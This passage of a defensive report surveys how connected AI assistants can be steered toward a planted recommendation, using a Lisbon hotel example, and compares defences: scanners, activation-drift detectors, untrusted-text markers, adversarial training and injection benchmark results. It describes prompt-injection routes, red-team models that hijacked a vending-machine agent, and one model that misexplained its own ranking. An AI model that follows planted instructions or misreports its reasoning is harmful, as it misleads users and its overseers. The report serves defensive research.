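| Untrusted input | Kept out | Kept out, along with honest reviews |
| Private data | Kept out, because the mailbox is closed | Can steer the advice, but without the user's notes to draw on |
| Acting without approval | Can steer the advice | Can steer the advice |

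The travel assistant in Meta's example gives up the last of these. It searches the web and uses the traveller's private information, but asks for confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. The confirmation step stops bookings that the user never wanted, but not those that the assistant has persuaded the user to accept.

Meta lists "misinformation in the agent's response" among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule may not prevent. "Lower-consequence" is a fair description for advice about a hotel room, but it is harder to accept for advice about £5,000 of shares or a health problem. Meta also warns that users may confirm a request without reading it.

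The rule also applies to one session at a time, and a fresh context counts as a new session. If an assistant has stored a false preference for the Corvane, it can bring that preference into a session that reads no outside text. A developer who applies the rule would have to treat memory as untrusted input unless the system knows where each entry came from.

### Vetted workflows

Geambasu and colleagues, at Google and Columbia University, propose an AI Workflow Store to replace the plans that today's assistants improvise in seconds for each request. Teams of AI agents would design, test and attack each workflow before release, with human experts able to review it, and many users would share the result. The proposal relies on two hypotheses: that this process can produce safer workflows, and that enough people would reuse each one to justify the resources spent on it. The paper reports no measurements.

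Geambasu and colleagues' main example is a recommendation that arrives by email. A plan written on the spot might search for messages from "Bob" that mention Airbnb, have a model extract the details, and make the booking. They criticise CaMeL, among others, because a fixed plan can still rest on the untested assumption that the message comes from the right Bob.

Their alternative works inside the email program. When a message recommends a place to stay and links to an approved booking site, the program shows a booking button, and the user decides whether to click it. They say that if an attacker fools the model that classifies the messages, the worst result is a misplaced link rather than a misdirected payment.

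Someone promoting the Corvane wants a misplaced link. The design checks the site and not the sender, so an email praising the hotel would get a button because the hotel is on a legitimate booking site. But the button appears beside the message, where the user can see who is making the recommendation, which the assistant's hotel advice doesn't show. The promoter would have to persuade the user under a stranger's name, without the assistant's endorsement.

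Geambasu and colleagues claim only that a process with time for testing could discover and compare designs like this one, not that this one is right. The design also covers a narrow request, but someone who asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon needs a workflow that reads listings and reviews, which may be false however carefully the workflow is engineered. The store would also bring a risk that the paper calls discovery hijacking, in which an illegitimate workflow replaces a trusted one when the assistant looks for a match.

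For recommendations, the main advantage of a workflow may be that it stays the same from one user to the next. If a developer uses paired runs to test a plan the assistant improvised, the assistant may never write that plan again. Results from the same test on a shared hotel workflow would apply to everyone who uses it, until the workflow, the model or one of the connectors changes.

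## Defences that detect, resist or check a steered recommendation

An assistant that takes flight times from the mailbox and reviews from the booking site still reads strangers' text, however carefully the developer separates the sources. The developer can scan that text before the model reads it, use a model that resists instructions in it, or check the recommendation before the user sees it.

### Scanning what comes in

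A content scanner reads each email, web page or tool result and estimates whether it contains an attack. The host can then remove the text or warn the user. The simplest scanners search for phrases from known attacks, so an attacker can get past them by rewording the attack. Known-answer detection instead gives a model the text after an instruction to repeat a secret word and ignore whatever follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text, and the scanner rejects the text.

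These methods look for instructions, so the filter in *Utility Under Attack* missed every false memory. An email saying that the organisers enjoyed staying at the Hotel Corvane contains no instruction for a scanner to find, unlike one that orders the assistant to rank the hotel first.

False alarms also limit a scanner's usefulness, because hostile emails are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of planted emails and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones. In a mailbox with 5,000 emails, five of them planted, it would catch about five attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. If the host hides every flagged email, it could hide the airline's confirmation.

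### Watching for a shift in the conversation

Some detectors look at what the text does to the model. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Conversation Drift in MCP via Latent Polytope*, use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their detector first records the activations for about 1,000 legitimate queries, called anchors. For a new input x, it measures the distance to each anchor q at one layer of the model and adds up the distances:

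D(x) = Σ ‖a(x) − a(qⱼ)‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations for the last piece of the input. A large total means the input affects the model differently from ordinary queries. In the working version, a decision tree (a simple classifier) uses the distances to accept or reject the input.

Shi and colleagues tested three small open models on three sets of questions. They report AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For one of the question sets, they also replaced five words in each attack with synonyms.

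| Attack | AUROC, all tests | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.981–0.994 | 0.989–0.990 | 0.862–0.874 |
| False information | 0.915–0.997 | 0.949–0.977 | 0.941–0.979 |
| Hijacking the topic | 0.966–0.999 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.986–0.995 |

These high scores come from a test that was easier than real use. The table shows the detector's best result from five layers, but a developer would have to choose a layer before the attack arrived. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so the scores don't show how many honest emails the detector would reject. The detector needs the model's activations, so a developer who rents a model over the internet usually can't use it.

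The results for false information need particular care because the detector may have learned to tell news-like text from plain questions. Shi and colleagues took the false information from a collection of fake news and worked it into text resembling users' questions, while the anchors were ordinary queries. If the detector did learn this difference, it could also flag true news stories. Shi and colleagues didn't test altered prices or ratings.

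The researchers also did not measure recommendations. Their hijacking attacks pull the model away from the user's subject, and one of their hostile example inputs tells the model to say it hates humans. If a model read a planted paragraph about a Lisbon hotel while handling a request for one, the conversation would probably shift much less. A cross-domain attack can look ordinary by the time the assistant gives its advice, because the planted text is already on the same subject.

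### When there is nothing to detect

True but slanted text contains no instructions or false statements. If a guest praises the Corvane's breakfast but doesn't mention the road, every sentence in the review could have come from an honest guest. A scanner strict enough to reject that review would reject most reviews.

Plausible false data is just as hard to spot. A room price of €170 looks the same whether or not it is true, and in the investment experiments by Wu and colleagues, monitors missed risk scores that were wrong by one point. A developer can compare a figure with its past values, which would catch a euro exchange rate that jumps from 86 to 90 pence overnight. An attacker could avoid that check by moving the rate a little each day, and a hotel that has just joined the booking site has no past prices to compare.

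### Marking text as untrusted

The host can label each piece of text with the connector that supplied it. For example, it can wrap an email in markers that name the source and add an instruction to treat everything inside them as information only. The host also has to strip any imitation markers from the email, or an attacker could make the quoted text appear to end early. Some developers repeat the user's request after the outside text so that the user's instruction comes last.

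Used alone, such reminders work only if the model follows them. Shi and colleagues compared their detector with a repeated request and a plain warning to ignore instructions. The request and the warning both had relatively low success rates on the three small models. Stricter designs put instructions and data in fixed, separate formats, or attach a cryptographic signature to genuine instructions. Checking for a signature could show that an order to promote the Corvane didn't come from the user.

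Marking helps less when the text contains no instructions. The assistant needs guest reviews to judge noise, so it can't disregard them just because they are marked. The marker only identifies them as written by a guest, and the model still has to decide how much to believe the guest. The marker also disappears if the assistant summarises the email into memory without recording the source.

### Training models to resist

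Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with an attacking model, GPT-Red. GPT-Red is rewarded when it makes a defending model fail, and the defending models are rewarded when they resist the attack and still finish the user's task. Both sides train at the same time, so the attacks get harder as the defenders improve.

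GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut a product's price to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. The result in July 2026 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, meaning attacks placed in the user's own message. Refusals of legitimate requests are the closest equivalent to false alarms for this kind of training, and OpenAI reports that they did not increase.

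Such training may do little for advice, because the defender can still earn its reward after giving a steered recommendation. If it recommends the Corvane, it has finished the user's task and taken no forbidden action. It would lose the reward only if OpenAI had counted a steered recommendation as a failure, and the published examples concern stolen data and unauthorised actions.

Training can also overcorrect, as when Claude Opus 4.6 pushed down the brand that a planted instruction promoted. A test that records only whether the attacker succeeded would score this as perfect resistance.

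### What the 2026 system cards report

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card's comparison with other models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

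| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An attacker can send more than one email, so the number of attempts matters. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. The average success rate can therefore be low even if the attack usually works on a few tasks.

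OpenAI's own figures for Sol, reported by Help Net Security, show accuracy above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks. This is close to the single-attempt result, where a 3.1% attack success rate means that the model resisted about 97% of the time. The tests differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows how much the impression depends on whether a developer reports one attempt or 15.

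The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

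Safeguards have since improved. Attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios with them. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The safeguards combine a scanner for incoming text with a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. Only the scanner could help against steered advice, but Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the two. In Anthropic's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5, safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%.

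Other developers have published fewer comparable results. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi calls the model's resistance "world class" but complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

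In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which provides independent figures. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also does private work for AI laboratories. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, even though Nvidia had helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. The choice of model is clearly one of the larger decisions a developer makes about this risk.

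None of these published figures separately covers recommendations or attacks that cross from one domain to another. Gray Swan, working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States, ran a competition in which attackers also had to avoid notice. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that no model withstood them all. Hiding steered advice takes different skills from hiding an unauthorised action, because the advice has to appear in the reply and the action does not.

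Results on fixed attacks can overstate protection, because a real attacker can change the text after seeing what the defence blocks.

### A harmful link in a travel plan

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares 34 models and includes a case close to the hotel example. A travel assistant has read several websites and is writing a seven-day itinerary for Armenia. One of the websites, a travel site, contains text meant to put a link to a fake payment page in the itinerary.

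The benchmark has ten such cases, and each tests a single call to the model. The researchers supply the full context, insert the attack and score the output from 0 to 1. Each case comes in three versions: a basic prompt, a stronger prompt with more harmless material, and the basic prompt with the model also judging its own output. To collect attacks, Bazinska and colleagues had 947 people try to break the ten assistants in a game. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The benchmark uses the 210 best.

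Those 210 scored an average of 0.56 across the models, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the researchers released publicly. A developer who tested only with the public set could end up far too confident.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model with each kind of defence. Reasoning before answering helped most models, but not the smallest. Larger models were not reliably safer. With reasoning on, Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 0.28, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.36 and Qwen3-32B 0.59 (lower is better). All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers didn't measure how well the models did ordinary tasks, so a model that ignored most outside text could have scored well.

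The travel case measures how much of the link's text appears in the reply, not the quality of the recommendation. An itinerary that sent the user to a bad hotel in Armenia would therefore score zero if it left out the link. A reply that quoted the link to warn against it would count as a successful attack.

In another case, a user uploads a report on a company called PonziCorp, and text planted in the report tries to make the assistant recommend the investment. The score depends on whether the recommendation field contains the positive verdict the attacker wants. This is the closest any of these model comparisons comes to testing recommendation hijacking. But the planted text and the advice share a domain, the result is only one-tenth of the overall score, and the formula doesn't subtract how often the model would have recommended the company without the planted text.

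The ranking also poorly predicts how a model handles persuasion. Haiku 4.5 ranked first here, but persuasive wording alone swayed it in Paeng's earbud test.

Bazinska and colleagues suggest studying longer routes by splitting an attack into steps, such as a web page corrupting a research report and the report then misleading a trading assistant. They score each step and take the lower score as a lower bound on the overall risk. For that one chain, however, the lower score is an upper bound, because both steps have to succeed. If the first step works half the time, and the second works 40% of the time when the first has succeeded, the whole chain works 20% of the time.

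### Repeating the request with one source removed

A developer can check an answer for steering without recognising the attack, by repeating the hotel request with one source removed and seeing whether the recommendation changes. With six sources, this takes seven runs, one with all the sources and six that each leave out a different one.

In this invented case, the user's request gives the dates and the area, so the assistant needs only the booking site. The attacker promotes the Corvane in an email alone or in both an email and a web page. Either text is enough to change the answer.

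| Source removed | First choice, promotion in the email only | First choice, promotion in the email and on a web page |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corvane | Corvane |
| Email | Quieter hotel | Corvane |
| Calendar | Corvane | Corvane |
| Web search | Corvane | Corvane |
| Notes | Corvane | Corvane |
| Market data | Corvane | Corvane |
| Hotel booking | No room found | No room found |
| *Extra run:* email and web search | Quieter hotel | Quieter hotel |

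The seven runs detect the email's effect when only the email carries the claim. When the web page carries the same claim, each text masks the effect of the other, and only the eighth run detects them. An attacker might not need the web page. If the assistant copies a digest of new email into the user's notes, the promotion will be in both the mailbox and the notes.

Testing every pair of sources would add 15 runs, for 22 in all, and testing every possible combination would take 64. Running the assistant with only the calendar, notes and booking site, then with each remaining source added by itself, would take only four more runs. In the case above, adding either the email or the web search would switch the answer to the Corvane, so these runs would expose both. They would miss an attack whose two parts work only together, but the original seven runs would catch it, because removing either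 part would break the attack.

A real assistant doesn't give the same answer every time, so each version has to be run many times. At 50 runs each, seven versions need 350 runs, which is reasonable before release but not while a user waits for a hotel recommendation. In live use, the host could make one extra run without the source least relevant to the request, and only for expensive decisions.

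A changed answer doesn't prove an attack, because the email may be genuine. The developer can then restore only the facts the task needs, such as the flight times. If the quieter hotel stays first, something else in the email was promoting the Corvane. The developer can also check which hotels rise when a source is removed, in case a cautious model had ranked one lower because of that source.

Paeng used a similar step when he replaced the altered earbud document with an unrelated review. But no published experiment appears to have measured how reliably removing a source detects steered advice from a connected assistant.

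### Checking facts against data the attacker can't change

Asking the model to check its own work fails if it reads the same false figures again, as it did in *Sell Me This Stock*. An independent check uses data from somewhere the attacker can't write. For the Lisbon request, ordinary code outside the model could do the following:

1. Read the price limit and the need for quiet from settings that only the user can change.
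2. Convert each price with a central bank's published exchange rate.
3. Look up each hotel's address on an official noise map.
4. Remove the hotels that fail, and let the model rank the rest.

With the true exchange rate, the quiet rival at €180 goes back on the list, and the noise map rules out the Corvane. Code has to remove the Corvane, because a warning alone didn't improve the advice in the investment experiments.

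This check works whether the promotion came from an email, a memory or a false listing, because it tests the hotel rather than the text. It is especially useful against cross-domain attacks, where the developer may not know which source to suspect. However, it needs independent data, because two booking sites that copy the hotel's own description will match on the courtyard even if the description is false.

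This defence can enforce only requirements that someone has written down and someone else has measured. Public records don't show whether the staff are kind or the beds are comfortable. A hotel promoted by the attacker will therefore pass if it is quiet and affordable, even if it is otherwise poor. The user is then worse off, but still has a room that meets both stated needs.

### Showing the user what decided the ranking

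Many assistants list the pages they used, but a citation doesn't show whether a page changed the answer. Nestaas and colleagues found that the page that changed it may not be cited at all. The model's own explanation is also unreliable, as it was for Opus 4.6 in the earbud test.

The host could build a better display from the source-removal runs, such as "Without an email from an unknown sender, the first choice would be a different hotel." The user doesn't need to understand prompt injection to find that odd. The host's own software should write this message, because planted text could cause the model to omit it or give a harmless-sounding reason instead.

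A line like this would appear only when an unexpected source changed the result, so users would have less reason to ignore it than a warning on every answer. We don't know whether they would act on it, because the labels in the book study marked products as sponsored and didn't say what the assistant would otherwise have recommended. An attacker could also send the email under the name of the meeting's organisers, which would make the line look like a good reason to book.

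### Which defence covers which route

In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the defence, or something close to it, against that route. Many of those tests measured data theft or unauthorised actions rather than advice. "Inferred" means the verdict is based on how the defence works. "Separation" refers to designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. "False data" means plausible but false figures. The table leaves out memory controls, which apply only to memory entries.

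| Attack route | Scanners and shift detectors | Marking and training | Separation | Source removal, with the result shown | Independent data check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in content | **Partly covered.** Tested: they catch many open orders, but rewording can weaken them. | **Partly covered.** Tested: 2.0% to 43.9% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, depending on the model. | **Partly covered.** Tested: it blocks forbidden actions, but its policies don't judge advice. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it exposes one planted text, but two can hide each other. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it removes an unsuitable target but not a suitable one. |
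| Malicious tool | **Partly covered.** Tested: detectors can spot hostile orders, but earlier defences did little against plausible helper tools. | **Partly covered.** Tested: models differ in resisting a poisoned description, but a false result contains no order to resist. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it limits what the output can trigger, but a false price still counts as a price. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: a run without the tool shows its effect, unless the task needs the tool. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it catches false figures, but only those with an outside record. |
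| Memory entry | **Partly covered.** Tested: a general filter caught no false memories, while one built for memory caught 82.1% of planted opinions. | **Partly covered.** Tested: models that wrote their own memory saved 64.2% to 99.8% of the false entries. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it works only if each entry keeps a correct record of its source. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: memory counts as a seventh source, so the check takes eight runs. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it can reject a noisy hotel but can't check a stored taste. |
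| False data | **Not covered.** Tested: monitors missed small changes to risk scores. | **Not covered.** Tested: all eight models in the investment study relied on false figures. | **Not covered.** Inferred: the figure comes from a source with permission to supply it. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it shows that a source mattered, not that its data was false. | **Covered.** Inferred: it corrects any figure that has a reliable outside record. |
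| Persuasive wording | **Not covered.** Inferred: honest praise and slanted praise look alike. | **Not covered.** Tested: wording alone raised a product's rate in Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 26% to 70%. | **Not covered.** Inferred: the assistant needs the reviews and listings that carry the wording. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it can remove an article, but removing a hotel's listing removes the hotel. | **Partly covered.** Inferred: it checks facts but not emphasis or omissions. |
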